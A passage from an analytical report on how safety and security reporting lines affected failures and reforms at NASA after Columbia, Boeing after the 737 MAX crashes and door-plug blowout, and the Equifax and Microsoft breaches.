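- control the system for reporting hazards, and study trends across the whole shuttle;
- verify independently that a shuttle was ready to launch.

Headquarters would fund the authority directly, and the authority would have no responsibility for costs or schedules. Under a separate recommendation, meant to address the weakness left over from 1986, the headquarters safety office would get its own resources and direct authority over everyone in the shuttle programme's safety organisation.

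Stephen Turcotte, a member of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, said that the shuttle programme "should not be deciding its own margins", as quoted by Warwick on the aviation news site FlightGlobal. In 2003 NASA listed 4,222 shuttle components whose failure could destroy the vehicle and kill its crew, and the programme had granted itself waivers for 3,233 of them. More than a third of these waivers had not been reviewed in the previous ten years.

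The right to decide what counts as an anomaly could have made a difference to Columbia. In October 2002, foam from the same part of the tank hit a booster on another shuttle. Programme managers declined to classify this as an in-flight anomaly and let two more shuttles launch, the second of which was Columbia, before anyone had to deal with it. Under the board's plan, people with no launch date to meet would have decided how to classify the strike. OpenAI's responders made a similar decision on 27 June 2026, when they classified a network scan as part of a test.

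### The navy's SUBSAFE programme

One of the board's models was SUBSAFE, a US Navy programme meant to ensure that submarines keep water out and can surface if some gets in. The navy began it two months after the submarine Thresher sank in April 1963 with 129 people aboard. It restricted how deep each submarine could dive and how it could manoeuvre until the submarine had passed a new independent certification.

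SUBSAFE divides authority among three groups. Programme managers are responsible for cost and schedule, a technical authority owns the safety requirements, and a third organisation verifies compliance. A programme manager who wants to depart from a requirement needs the agreement of both other groups. At NASA, the shuttle's programme manager had to weigh cost, schedule and safety against each other.

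The navy's reactor programme, by contrast, makes the engineers who own the technical requirements responsible for safety too. That reduces the risk, described in *Creating an Effective Safety Department*, that people outside the safety department will treat safety as that department's job.

The navy has not lost a SUBSAFE-certified submarine at sea since the programme began. (Scorpion sank in 1968, but the navy had not yet certified it.) The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that, besides the three-way division, SUBSAFE had clear requirements, few waivers, a budget that was fairly safe from cuts, and extensive training about the loss of Thresher and Scorpion. The navy introduced all of these together, so nobody can tell how well the division would have worked on its own. Submarines also differ from shuttles in that the navy operates many vessels of similar design, whereas the shuttle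 was still an experimental vehicle after more than 100 flights.

The board's choice of examples is another reason for caution. It chose three organisations for their good safety records and did not look for organisations with a similar structure and bad records. Only one of its examples has a comparison group. The Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that independently verifies rockets for the US Air Force, reported a 2.9% probability of failure for the launches it checked, against 14.6% for commercial launches. But the corporation was reporting on its own work, and the air force may also have used better-tested rockets or spent more on each one.

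### What NASA did with its technical authority

NASA first gave the technical authority to its chief engineer, who delegated it to senior specialists, known as warrant holders, whose funding did not come from the shuttle programme. This arrangement lasted only until 2006, when NASA, under a new administrator, Michael Griffin, moved the authority into the field centres, mainly to their engineering departments. Programme managers then answered to the administrator through one chain, while engineers, safety officers and medical officers with technical authority answered through another. The programme manager still made most decisions, but a specialist who disagreed could appeal through the second chain, as far as the administrator if necessary.

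This gave Rocha's successors something he had lacked, a recognised way to go over a manager's head. It also kept the checkers close to the hardware, which Woods considers essential. The drawback is that field centres depend on big programmes for much of their work, so a centre's director may not welcome an engineer who holds one up. The new version was probably better informed than the one the board had proposed, and somewhat less independent. (Boeing also gave its engineers a separate reporting line after the 737 MAX crashes.)

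The results are hard to judge. According to BTW Media, an independent task group found that NASA had met the intent of 12 of the 15 recommendations it had to carry out before the shuttle flew again. Discovery then took off in July 2005 and soon shed a large piece of foam from another part of its tank. NASA grounded the shuttle again to redesign the tank.

The shuttle flew 22 more times after the loss of Columbia before it was retired in 2011, and every crew came home. This record is weak evidence that the shuttle had become safer. Between the two accidents, NASA had flown 87 missions in a row without losing a crew, under the arrangements that the board condemned. If the risk had stayed at its earlier average of two losses in 113 flights, the chance of completing 22 flights safely would still have been about two in three.

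### Accepted habits or reporting lines?

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that NASA's managers and engineers had gradually come to regard a dangerous fault as normal while following the rules. She called this the "normalization of deviance", and argued that the managers had not knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. Vaughan later advised the Columbia board.

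NASA came to accept known defects in small steps. The shuttle's designers did not expect hot gas to damage the O-rings. When it did, engineers studied the damage, concluded that the joint could tolerate it, and recommended flying again. The next time, they had a precedent, and the damage seemed to confirm their analysis. When worse damage appeared, they widened the range they considered acceptable. The Rogers Commission described a similar sequence, in which NASA and Thiokol first failed to recognise the problem, then failed to fix it, and finally treated it as an acceptable risk. NASA came to accept foam strikes in the same way, and by 2003 many people there thought of them as damage to repair after landing.

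If Vaughan is right, a new reporting line may achieve little, because the people in the new office will bring the old beliefs. There is good evidence for this. O'Connor had a direct line to the administrator and did not use it to get the pictures. Rocha's own team told managers on 24 January that its analysis, despite its uncertainties, did not show a danger to the flight, and two days later Rocha accepted the last part of that analysis. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board warned that an organisation's culture can survive reorganisations and changes of key staff.

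But shared habits do not explain the engineers who objected. Thiokol's engineers opposed the Challenger launch the night before, and Rocha thought it was wrong to refuse pictures of Columbia. Neither had come to see the danger as normal, at least at that point. They failed to change the decisions because the people who could act on their warnings were also responsible for the schedule, and nobody else had the authority to overrule those people. The Rogers Commission likewise blamed a management structure that allowed safety problems to bypass key shuttle managers.

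Culture and structure are also difficult to separate. Vaughan's account includes "structural secrecy", in which the division of work in a large organisation hides information from people who need it. The foam strike of October 2002 came to seem normal partly because the programme had the right to decide how to classify it. Culture probably better explains why the danger looked small to so many people, and structure why the few who disagreed had no effect. A reorganisation that addresses only structure will help mainly when somebody objects.

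The board also recommended that NASA arrange for the military to routinely photograph every shuttle in orbit. Under that arrangement, Rocha would not have had to prove a mandatory need for images, and there would have been no request for Ham to cancel.

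## Boeing's engineers and safety office after the 737 MAX crashes

Boeing also reorganised after two disasters, and outsiders later examined whether the new reporting lines worked. On 29 October 2018 a new 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 another 737 MAX, operated by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people. On both flights a faulty sensor triggered the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots struggled to raise it.

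The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) is the fullest account of how Boeing worked before the crashes. It draws on about 600,000 pages of records and two dozen interviews. Democratic staff wrote it, and the committee's Republican members called it partisan, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The emails and survey figures it reproduces are therefore more useful than its judgements about motives.

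### Who managed the engineers

Boeing confirmed to FlightGlobal that its engineers reported to managers inside separate business units before the reorganisation. The leaders of the 737 MAX programme kept a countdown clock in their conference room to remind staff of the schedule. After the aircraft's first flight, Boeing gave Michael Teal, the programme's chief project engineer, restricted stock options to thank him for keeping to that schedule.

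Teal approved the main design decisions but did not supervise any engineers. "None of them worked for me but all of them worked for me," he told the committee's staff. In March 2016 he relied on the engineers' advice when he approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power over the aircraft at low speed. He said he did not know at the time that MCAS relied on a single sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a Boeing test pilot had struggled to deal with it in a simulator.

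The committee concluded that this structure contributed to a lack of accountability. That is plausible, but a chief engineer with formal control over the same people might not have known these facts either. Although Teal already had the right to reject the redesign, he lacked the information that would have given him a reason to do so.

### Employees who acted for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve every new airliner design in the United States. It has too few staff to check everything, so the law allows it to delegate some of the work to employees of the manufacturer. About 1,500 people at Boeing held this authority, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them. They were called authorised representatives while Boeing was developing the MAX. In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the MAX to Boeing, and by November 2016 it had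 delegated 79 of 91.

The representatives therefore had decision rights from the regulator, but Boeing paid them and its managers supervised them. Under an older system, the FAA had appointed such people individually, and each had a regular contact at the agency. Under the newer one, Boeing appointed them, and its managers and advisers filtered their communication with the FAA's experts. This filtering saved the FAA from many queries, but a review by several countries' aviation authorities found that it also hindered the free communication of concerns.

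In November 2016 Boeing surveyed its representatives about pressure from colleagues and managers, and more than 520 took part. Of those who responded, 39% said they had experienced what they perceived as undue pressure, and four-fifths of that group had experienced it more than once. The survey also showed that 29% worried about the consequences of reporting undue pressure. When members of Congress asked about the survey, Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, emphasised that 97% understood the process for reporting it. However, people may know a procedure well and still be afraid to use it. One weakness of the survey is that people who had felt pressure may have been keener to answer.

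### Warnings about MCAS

In November 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and called the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. Boeing repeated the finding in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, and at least four authorised representatives knew of it. The committee found no evidence that anyone told the FAA, though no rule required Boeing to do so.

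In 2015 a representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor. In June 2016, after a test flight in which MCAS worked against the pilot, a representative again raised the danger of faulty sensor readings. Colleagues at Boeing, particularly the test pilots, discounted the concern, and the representative did not report it to the FAA. More than two years later, faulty sensor readings and repeated MCAS activation contributed to both crashes.

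A different reporting line could have helped here. The representative took the concern to people working on the aircraft, they disagreed, and the matter ended. A manager outside the programme might have asked for a second opinion or called the FAA, but might also have deferred to the test pilots, much as NASA's head of safety deferred to the shuttle's managers over the photographs of Columbia.

Boeing also had a financial reason to keep MCAS inconspicuous. Its contract with Southwest Airlines, which had ordered 200 MAXs, required Boeing to cut the price of each by at least $1 million if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous model. At a meeting in June 2013, Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, because calling it a new function might lead to more certification work and training. An authorised representative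 agreed with the plan.

Putting the representatives on the FAA's payroll would not have fully solved the problem. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts and sided with Boeing on at least two safety questions, one about the MAX's rudder cables and one about lightning protection on the 787.

### A warning from the factory

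Ed Pierson was a senior manager at Boeing's 737 MAX assembly plant in Renton, Washington. In June 2018 he wrote to Scott Campbell, the general manager of the 737 programme, that pressure to meet the schedule was damaging quality and that he was hesitant to put his own family on a Boeing aircraft. They met five weeks later. Pierson, a retired naval officer, said the military would halt production in such conditions. Campbell replied, by Pierson's account, that the military "is not a profit-making organization", and Boeing kept increasing production.

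After the Lion Air crash, Pierson, who had retired by then, wrote to Muilenburg and took his concerns to the company's lawyers. On 19 February 2019 he wrote to every member of the board. No director replied, and the second crash happened less than three weeks later. Boeing cut production from 52 aircraft a month to 42 that April and suspended it in January 2020.

The committee found no evidence that the problems Pierson described contributed to either crash, so heeding him might not have prevented them. His case is still useful because he did what reformers often recommend and took his concerns past management to the board. The board had no committee devoted to safety, so probably no director thought it was their job to answer him. In a complaint published by the Office of the New York State Comptroller, shareholders alleged that Boeing had no mechanism for bringing safety concerns about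 the MAX to its board.

### What Boeing changed in 2019

A temporary committee of the board reviewed Boeing's policies between April and August 2019. The full board adopted the committee's recommendations in September, and the company reorganised in several steps.

Boeing's largest step was to have its engineers report to the chief engineer, Greg Hyslop, who reported to the chief executive. Boeing's *Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report* (2022) puts the number of engineers at 50,000. Boeing then combined safety teams from several business units in a new Product and Services Safety organisation. Its head, Beth Pasztor, reported jointly to Hyslop and to a new Aerospace Safety Committee of the board, as Boeing (2019) announced on 30 September.

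According to Boeing (2019), its board recommended moving the representatives who certified aircraft for the FAA into the safety organisation. In 2021 Boeing separated the office that administers these representatives' work from its design engineers and business units.

| Change | Part of the team's placement that changed | Weakness it addressed |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers report to the chief engineer | Reporting line | Business units managed the engineers who judged their designs |
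| One safety organisation for the company | Reporting line of safety staff | Safety teams worked separately in several units |
| Head of safety reports partly to a board committee | Access to the board | No group of directors had the job of hearing safety concerns |
| Certification staff move away from design teams | Reporting line | Representatives worked for people with a stake in approval |
| All safety reports go to the chief engineer for review | Escalation | Reports could stop within a unit |

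Access to the board was a gain, because a future head of safety could take a concern to directors whose job was to consider it. The reporting lines were more of a compromise. Hyslop ran both the engineers who designed aircraft and the organisation that checked the aircraft's safety, so that organisation was independent of the aircraft programmes but not of engineering. NASA accepted a similar compromise in 2006, when it placed most of its technical authority in engineering departments. Pasztor had previously run safety and compliance for Boeing's airliner business and led the administration of its certification staff, so she knew the work well but also had a reason to defend how Boeing had done it.

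The changes did less to alter who could make decisions. An official panel's later list of Boeing's reforms from 2019 to 2022 includes no new right for safety staff to stop a production line or hold back an aircraft. The new reporting line to the chief engineer was for engineers, while Pierson's warning had been about the factory.

### The Delaware ruling

Boeing's shareholders sued its directors in Delaware, and in September 2021 Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn refused to dismiss most of the case. The D&O Diary (2021) explains that the shareholders had sufficient grounds to allege two breaches of the directors' duty of oversight: the board had set up no way of overseeing safety before the Lion Air crash, and it had ignored warning signs between the two crashes.

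Zurn decided only that the allegations were strong enough to proceed. The court dismissed the claims against Boeing's officers, according to Potter Anderson's *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*. The parties settled for $237.5 million before any judgment on the facts, as JD Supra reports.

Even so, the ruling gives directors a strong reason to make sure that safety information reaches them. If safety is critical to the company's business, a board that waits for managers to report problems is taking a legal risk. But this kind of pressure comes late. Weinstein, Epstein and Lucas (2021), in *Boeing*, place the decision in a series of cases that each followed a "corporate trauma", and directors whose company has had no such trauma may not feel threatened by the ruling. Boeing's board had created its safety committee two years before the ruling, so the crashes were enough to prompt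 that change.

### The expert panel of 2023–2024

In a 2020 law, Congress ordered an independent review of how companies like Boeing manage safety and certify their own aircraft. An expert panel began the review in March 2023 and completed its report, the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, in February 2024. By then Boeing's new reporting lines had been in place for more than four years.

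The panel read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, analysed seven staff surveys, and held over 250 interviews with Boeing and FAA employees. The Boeing interviewees ranged from line workers to a board member. The panel made 27 findings and 53 recommendations.

The panel's method had some weaknesses. Boeing supplied the documents through two company contacts, and some employees said that company lawyers had briefed them before their interviews. One panel member managed an FAA office that oversees Boeing. These weaknesses are more likely to have softened the panel's criticism than exaggerated it.

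The panel found that the reorganisation of reporting lines had reduced, but not removed, the opportunities for managers to interfere with certification staff or retaliate against them, particularly in decisions about pay and furloughs. A representative's company supervisor still had authority over the representative's pay and career, and took part in the annual audit of the representative's work for the FAA. Some representatives who had raised concerns reported that their managers then behaved differently or gave them new assignments they had not requested.

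The change was also incomplete in practice. Although the panel said the structure had changed "on paper", some engineers who certified aircraft still reported to their old supervisors and had little or no contact with the new ones. Boeing's written procedures still described the previous structure. Boeing did not provide any of the data the panel requested on whether the company's measures to protect these staff were working.

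Separation also had drawbacks. Some employees hesitated to talk with the representatives who would judge a design about whether it met the rules. People could take heated discussions for interference. The panel thought the lack of open exchange during design might be hampering the engineering in some parts of the company. Woods warned that independent safety staff could lose touch with the work. At Boeing, the rules meant to protect the representatives from pressure seem to have also discouraged useful conversations.

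The panel found a "disconnect" between senior managers and everyone else on safety culture. Boeing introduced an internal reporting channel called Speak Up in 2019, and its documents described it as a preferred way to raise a concern. Many employees doubted that it was anonymous and preferred to tell their managers. The panel could not confirm that anyone systematically recorded and followed up those conversations. Managers could also end up investigating complaints from within their own chain of command. Whether Boeing acted on a warning from the shop floor could therefore still depend on one manager, even though its board now had a safety committee.

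Boeing had added safety to the formula for executives' annual bonuses, but the panel calculated that product safety accounted for only about 4% of the award for 2022.

### The missing bolts

On 5 January 2024, while the panel was finishing its work, a door plug came off the side of a 737-9 MAX climbing out of Portland, Oregon. A door plug fills an exit opening that an airline does not need. The National Transportation Safety Board's investigation page, *In-flight structural failure, Alaska Airlines flight 1282*, records that seven passengers and a flight attendant had minor injuries.

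The investigation took 17 months. Boeing factory workers had removed four bolts to open the door plug during a repair, and nobody put them back (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Any one of the four could have prevented the accident. Investigators never established who closed the plug (Michigan Public, 2025). Boeing's procedures reserved this job for specific technicians, but none of them was working at the time. The NTSB's *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* explains that nobody properly recorded the work, so no quality inspection took place. The NTSB gave the probable cause as Boeing's failure to provide adequate training, guidance and oversight to its factory workers, and criticised the FAA's inspections and audits as ineffective.

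The door plug failure was different in kind from the failures over MCAS. In 2016 somebody knew about the danger and told colleagues, but nothing changed. A protected reporting line to someone outside the programme, or directly to the FAA, might have changed the outcome. With the door plug, inspectors did not know they had anything to inspect because the record was missing, and an inspector who reported straight to the board would not have known either. The remedies also differed. According to Flying's *NTSB Releases Final Report on Alaska Door Plug Failure*, the main recommendations to Boeing include redesigning the plug, introducing structured training and creating a way to track the removal of parts.

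Reporting lines may still have contributed to the accident. Jennifer Homendy, who chaired the NTSB, said the safety deficiencies behind it "should have been evident" to both Boeing and the FAA, CBS News reports. Boeing had been hearing about problems in its factories for years. By 2015 the FAA had 13 enforcement investigations open against the company, many of them over failures to correct known problems. Pierson's complaints about the Renton plant included tired employees, quality problems and departures from the proper process. If someone with authority over the factory had investigated them thoroughly in 2018, Boeing might have improved its record-keeping years before anyone opened that plug. The connection is loose, because much else changed in the meantime, and many experienced staff left during the pandemic.

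A better reporting line can help a company act on a pattern of warnings about a factory, but it cannot replace the record of a particular repair. Boeing's 2019 reforms mostly targeted engineers and certification, where the MCAS failures had occurred, and were much less likely to catch a mechanic's undocumented work.

Employees reported far more concerns after the accident. Boeing's *Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report* (2024) says submissions to Speak Up rose by more than 500% in the first two months of 2024, compared with the same period a year earlier. Boeing presents this as a sign of progress. It may be, but some of those concerns probably existed before January and were not reported through Speak Up. Reports also tend to rise soon after an accident.

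In September 2024 the FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024) accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of them for Boeing alone, and said the agency was tracking each one. In June 2025 Homendy credited Boeing's new chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, with many safety improvements but said the company had more to do, according to OPB (2025). Her praise was for safety in general, so it does not show whether managers can still penalize a representative through pay for refusing to approve a design.

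## Where the security chief reports: Equifax and Microsoft

Boeing's reforms moved the people who certified its aircraft further from the engineers who designed them. Equifax, an American credit bureau, had separated its security staff from its technology staff years before thieves stole the personal data of about 148 million people in 2017. Congressional investigators concluded that this separation had contributed to the breach. Equifax responded to the breach by giving its security chief a more senior boss. After intruders read US officials' email in 2023, a government review board criticised Microsoft's priorities but said little about who reported to whom. Microsoft responded by placing deputy security chiefs in its engineering divisions.

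### Why Equifax's security chief worked for the lawyers

The main source on Equifax is *The Equifax Data Breach* (2018), a report by the Republican staff of the House Oversight Committee. The committee's accompanying announcement, *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* (2018), describes a 14-month investigation that covered more than 122,000 pages of documents. Investigators also conducted transcribed interviews with three former employees: Susan Mauldin, the security chief; David Webb, the chief information officer (CIO); and Graeme Payne, a senior manager under Webb. All three had lost or left their jobs after the breach, so each had some reason to blame the company's structure.

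The House Oversight Committee Democrats published their own report and complained in *Top Dems Release New Staff Report on Equifax Breach* (2018) that the Republicans had left out their suggestions for preventing future breaches. The two parties disagreed mainly about whether Congress should pass stronger laws, which gives little reason to doubt the Republicans' account of events.

Equifax's security chief once reported to the CIO. According to the Republican staff, the company moved security into the legal department because the security chief and CIO at the time had fundamental disagreements. Both later left, but security stayed there. At the time of the breach, the security chief, Mauldin, reported to the chief legal officer, while the CIO, Webb, reported to the chief executive. Mauldin was not on the senior leadership team.

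Many security specialists reasonably advise companies not to have the security chief report to the CIO. The CIO has to keep systems running and deliver projects on time. Security work can interfere with both, and a CIO who controls the security budget can quietly put it off. Equifax's security chief reported to a lawyer instead, though not for this reason. That lawyer had no authority over the technology staff who had to carry out the security team's instructions, and a lawyer would struggle to judge whether they were doing so properly. The process safety manager at Texas City had a similar problem.

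### The missed patch

On 7 March 2017 the developers of Apache Struts, a free toolkit for building websites, announced a serious flaw and released a patch to fix it. The US government's computer emergency team alerted Equifax the next day. On 9 March Equifax's security staff emailed more than 400 people, telling anyone responsible for a system that used Struts to install the patch within 48 hours.

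One such system was a website where consumers could dispute errors in their credit files. It belonged to the technology side, and its design dated from the 1970s. Nobody patched it. Equifax had no complete list of what software ran where, so the security staff could not tell which of the 400 recipients needed to act. Company policy assigned duties to the "owner" of each system, but Equifax had not clearly designated owners for the dispute website. Security staff scanned for the flaw the following week but missed it.

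The Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported in 2019 that a developer who knew the website used Struts was not on the mailing list. The developer's manager was on it but did not forward the email.

So the security team had the warning but needed the technology team's knowledge to act on it. Only the chief executive, who could hardly supervise individual patches, had authority over both. Two years earlier, an internal audit had found more than 8,500 known flaws that staff had left open for over 90 days. Equifax never did a follow-up audit to check whether staff had fixed them.

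### The expired certificate

Attackers got in through the website on 13 May and stayed for 76 days. They found a file of unencrypted passwords, used it to reach 48 other databases, and ran about 9,000 searches. Equifax had a device for inspecting traffic leaving the website, but it couldn't decrypt that traffic because its digital certificate had expired, and nobody replaced it for 19 months. More than 300 of the company's certificates had expired, including 79 on equipment that monitored important systems.

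On 29 July, staff installed a new certificate and saw suspicious traffic almost at once. They blocked it, saw more the next day, and took the website offline. The chief executive, Richard Smith, heard about it on 31 July from Webb, the CIO, not from the security chief. Equifax hired outside investigators and told the FBI on 2 August. Smith testified that he learned only in mid-August that the attackers had probably stolen consumers' data. The board learned later that month, and Equifax told the public on 7 September.

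The technical response was quick once staff could see the traffic, but the public response was much worse. Worried consumers immediately overwhelmed the company's new website and call centres. Some of the website's developers had not known whom it was for, because managers had told them that an unnamed client had suffered a breach.

### What the investigators blamed on structure

The Republican staff identified two underlying causes. The first was the split between technology and security, which they said led to a gap between writing security policies and carrying them out. They gave the lapsed certificates as an example. The second was Equifax's strategy of growing quickly and buying other companies, which they said left it with old, complex systems. They attributed the poor service to consumers to a failure to prepare.

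The structural explanation accounts well for the missed patch, since patching needed two departments to co-operate. It is less convincing for the expired certificate, because monitoring traffic was security's own job and a security team under any boss could have kept a list of expiry dates. That lapse may instead have come from a shortage of staff or money, which a more senior security chief might have corrected.

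Equifax's leaders initially blamed the breach on one person who, Smith told Congress, had failed to pass on the instruction to patch. The day before Smith testified, the company had dismissed Payne for not forwarding the email of 9 March, although Payne was one of more than 400 recipients. If a company's defences depend on one manager forwarding an email, its procedure is at fault.

Mauldin and Webb retired that September, and Smith followed them within days. In February 2018 Equifax hired Jamil Farshchi as CISO, reporting to the chief executive. He had rebuilt security at the retailer Home Depot after a breach there. Equifax also replaced its head of technology, spent more than a billion dollars on technology and security, and made bonuses depend partly on a security measure. A 2019 settlement with federal and state authorities, worth up to $700 million, added outside assessments every two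 years and an annual certification by the board. Equifax had no other known theft on that scale in the next few years, but the new reporting line can be only part of the reason, because the company made so many other changes at the same time.

### The key that Microsoft stopped changing

In May and June 2023, hackers whom investigators linked to the Chinese government used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read the email of more than 500 people at 22 organisations. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. A signing key is a secret code that Microsoft's login system uses to mark a user's access token as genuine, so anyone who has the key can forge tokens.

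The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) is the official account. The board was a US government body that brought together officials and outside experts to investigate major intrusions. It found that Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021. Staff changed such keys by hand but stopped after a large outage in 2021, and Microsoft neither finished automating the process nor set up alerts for old keys. A separate flaw allowed a key meant for consumer accounts to open the accounts of governments and companies.

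Stopping the changes prioritised keeping the service running, which may have been sensible for a few weeks, but the old key still worked two years later. The board's published findings attribute the decision to the company and do not identify who made it or record whether security staff objected, so the first of the five questions, about who held the warning, cannot be answered well here.

The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion, because it paid extra for detailed logs and had written its own alert for unusual mailbox access. That alert had produced false alarms before, and the activity could have passed for normal, but the department's analysts investigated and contacted Microsoft on 16 June.

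Microsoft took ten days to realise the intruders were forging tokens, then worked through the night. It drew up 46 hypotheses about how they had obtained the key they used and gave each one to a team. Nine months later it still did not know, because it lacked the necessary logs. Microsoft had published a probable explanation in September 2023, but soon found that it had no evidence for part of that explanation. It told the Cyber Safety Review Board about the error in November but did not correct the public version until March 2024, after repeated questions.

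### A finding about priorities

The board concluded that Microsoft's culture "deprioritized both enterprise security investments and rigorous risk management". The board could support this by comparing Microsoft with its competitors, whereas investigators often blame culture because they cannot find a more precise cause. Google, Amazon and Oracle all described protections that would have blocked or limited such an attack. Google had rebuilt its login systems after hackers attacked it and other companies in 2009. These descriptions deserve some caution because they came from competitors, but they show that better protection was feasible.

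The board also quoted a 2002 email in which Bill Gates told all Microsoft staff to choose security over new features when the two conflicted. It judged that the company had since drifted from this principle. Woods describes attention fading in the same way in safety organisations.

The board recommended that Microsoft's chief executive and directors publish a plan for reform with dates, hold managers at every level to it, and consider giving security work priority over new features until security had improved substantially. (Anthropic did something similar in April 2026 when it moved product engineers to security.) The board did not recommend whom the CISO should report to.

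### Deputies in the engineering divisions

Microsoft started a reform programme, the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023 and expanded it after the board's report. In Microsoft's *Security above all else* (2024), Charlie Bell, then head of its security division, announced that the CISO would lead a new governance system, with deputy CISOs working alongside engineering teams. Senior executives would review progress every week, and the board of directors would review it every quarter. Microsoft also moved its specialists who track government-backed hackers into the CISO's organisation.

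By September 2024 Microsoft had appointed 13 deputy CISOs. Some covered functions that served the whole company, and others worked inside an engineering division, according to TechRepublic. GeekWire reported that they all answered to the office of the CISO, Igor Tsyganskiy. They formed a Cybersecurity Governance Council, which Microsoft made responsible for the company's overall cyber risk, defence and compliance (*Securing our future*, 2024). In 2025 Microsoft added three deputy posts, for suppliers, for business functions such as finance, and for compliance with European cybersecurity law.

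A deputy of this kind works close to the engineers but reports to someone outside their division. OpenAI could have chosen this arrangement for its safety staff in July 2026. How well it works depends on details Microsoft has not emphasised in public, such as whether the head of an engineering division has a say in the deputy's pay. Boeing's certification staff also had new reporting lines, but their old supervisors still influenced their careers.

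The announcements also give the deputies no explicit right to stop a release. Their job is to oversee, manage risk and report. A deputy who thinks a product is unsafe can raise it with Tsyganskiy's office and then at the weekly executive meeting. This is a good escalation route, but it depends on the executives agreeing.

Pay is supposed to make them more likely to agree. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Congress in June 2024 that security would determine a third of the individual performance element of senior executives' bonuses. That element is only part of the bonus, which is usually much smaller than an executive's share awards. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, asked the board to reduce his cash bonus for the year to June 2024 because of the security failures, and received about $5 million instead of nearly $11 million. His total pay still rose to about $79 million. The link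 to security probably matters more as a signal to staff than as a financial incentive for senior executives.

### Has it worked?

Of the many figures Microsoft has published, the most useful concern the controls that failed in 2023. By September 2024, the company was generating, storing and changing its signing keys automatically in special hardware, and keeping the relevant security logs for two years. Its standard token-checking software covered 73% of the tokens that its main business login system issued for Microsoft's own applications. These are real repairs, and changing keys automatically would have made the stolen key useless long before 2023.

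Other figures measure effort. Microsoft's April 2025 update, *Securing our future*, put the work at the equivalent of 34,000 engineers for 11 months. This shows that the company took the matter seriously, but not that its systems are now harder to break into. A November 2025 update reported that engineers' attitudes to security had improved by nine points since early 2024. Attitudes matter if the original problem was culture, but employees who know that security now counts in their performance reviews have a reason to answer favourably.

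Independent evidence is scarcer. The Cyber Safety Review Board cannot check whether Microsoft followed its advice, because the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the board's members in January 2025. Two events that July were discouraging. Hackers, some linked to China, broke into hundreds of organisations through flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, after the company's first patches proved incomplete. Dirk-jan Mollema, a Dutch security researcher, also reported a flaw in how an old part of Microsoft's login system checked tokens, which could have let an attacker take control of almost any customer's accounts. Microsoft fixed that flaw within days and found no sign that anyone had used it.

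The flaw Mollema found is more relevant because it was in the same kind of check that had failed in 2023, and an outsider found it more than a year after the deputies' system began. But it involved old code, and nobody knows how many similar flaws Microsoft's staff had already found and removed.

*Accountability, oversight and AI* (Geller, 2026) reports that by September 2026 Microsoft's leaders were saying they could see results, though they are not neutral judges. Conditions have also changed since the reforms began. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) describes attackers using advanced AI models to find flaws and combine them faster than people can. Successful attacks might therefore rise because attackers have improved, and even keeping the number steady might be an achievement.

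The leadership of Microsoft's security business has also changed. PYMNTS's *Microsoft’s New Security Chief Replaces Top Execs to Force an AI Overhaul* (2026) describes a reorganisation in July 2026 that combined engineering teams and put more effort into AI products. It mainly concerned the business that sells security products to customers, so it was not a judgement on the deputies. A company that sells security products can use "security" to mean either that business or the protection of its own systems, and growth in the business does not mean that its own systems are better protected.

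### Rank or reach

Equifax responded to its failure by making its CISO more senior, while Microsoft placed some of its CISO's staff where engineers make decisions. The two failures suggest what each approach could and could not have done.

| Failure | What a CISO under the chief executive could have done | What a deputy in the engineering division could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody at Equifax patched the dispute website | Demanded a full list of software and named owners | Known which team ran the website and checked that it had installed the patch |
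| Equifax's monitoring certificates expired | Won money for automatic renewal | Noticed that the division's traffic was going uninspected |
| Microsoft stopped changing its signing keys | Insisted on a deadline for the automatic replacement, if anyone had told them about the delay | Known about the delay and reported it outside the division |
| Microsoft put features ahead of security | Argued the point with the chief executive | Done little alone |

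High rank helps a security chief mainly with money and with conflicts between departments. It does not help them see what is happening several levels below. If Equifax's CISO had reported to the chief executive, the same email could still have gone to the same 400 people in March 2017, with much the same result.

Deputies supply that knowledge, but they may come to share the outlook of the engineers around them. A deputy in Microsoft's login division in 2021 would have lived through the outage and might have agreed that changing keys by hand was too dangerous. Reporting to the CISO helps only if the deputy sees a problem worth reporting. The CISO also needs enough standing to act on the report, or deputies could end up only documenting problems.

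The two remedies therefore work better together, and Microsoft used some of both, since its senior executives now review security every week. For a company that can make only one change, the better choice depends on where warnings get lost. Equifax's patch warning got lost between the security department and the people who ran the website, so deputies would probably have helped more than the change it made.

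### What statistical studies can add

Two cases cannot show which reporting line works best in general. Researchers have looked for patterns across many organisations, but few have measured whom the CISO reports to, and the evidence is less direct than people who give confident advice suggest.

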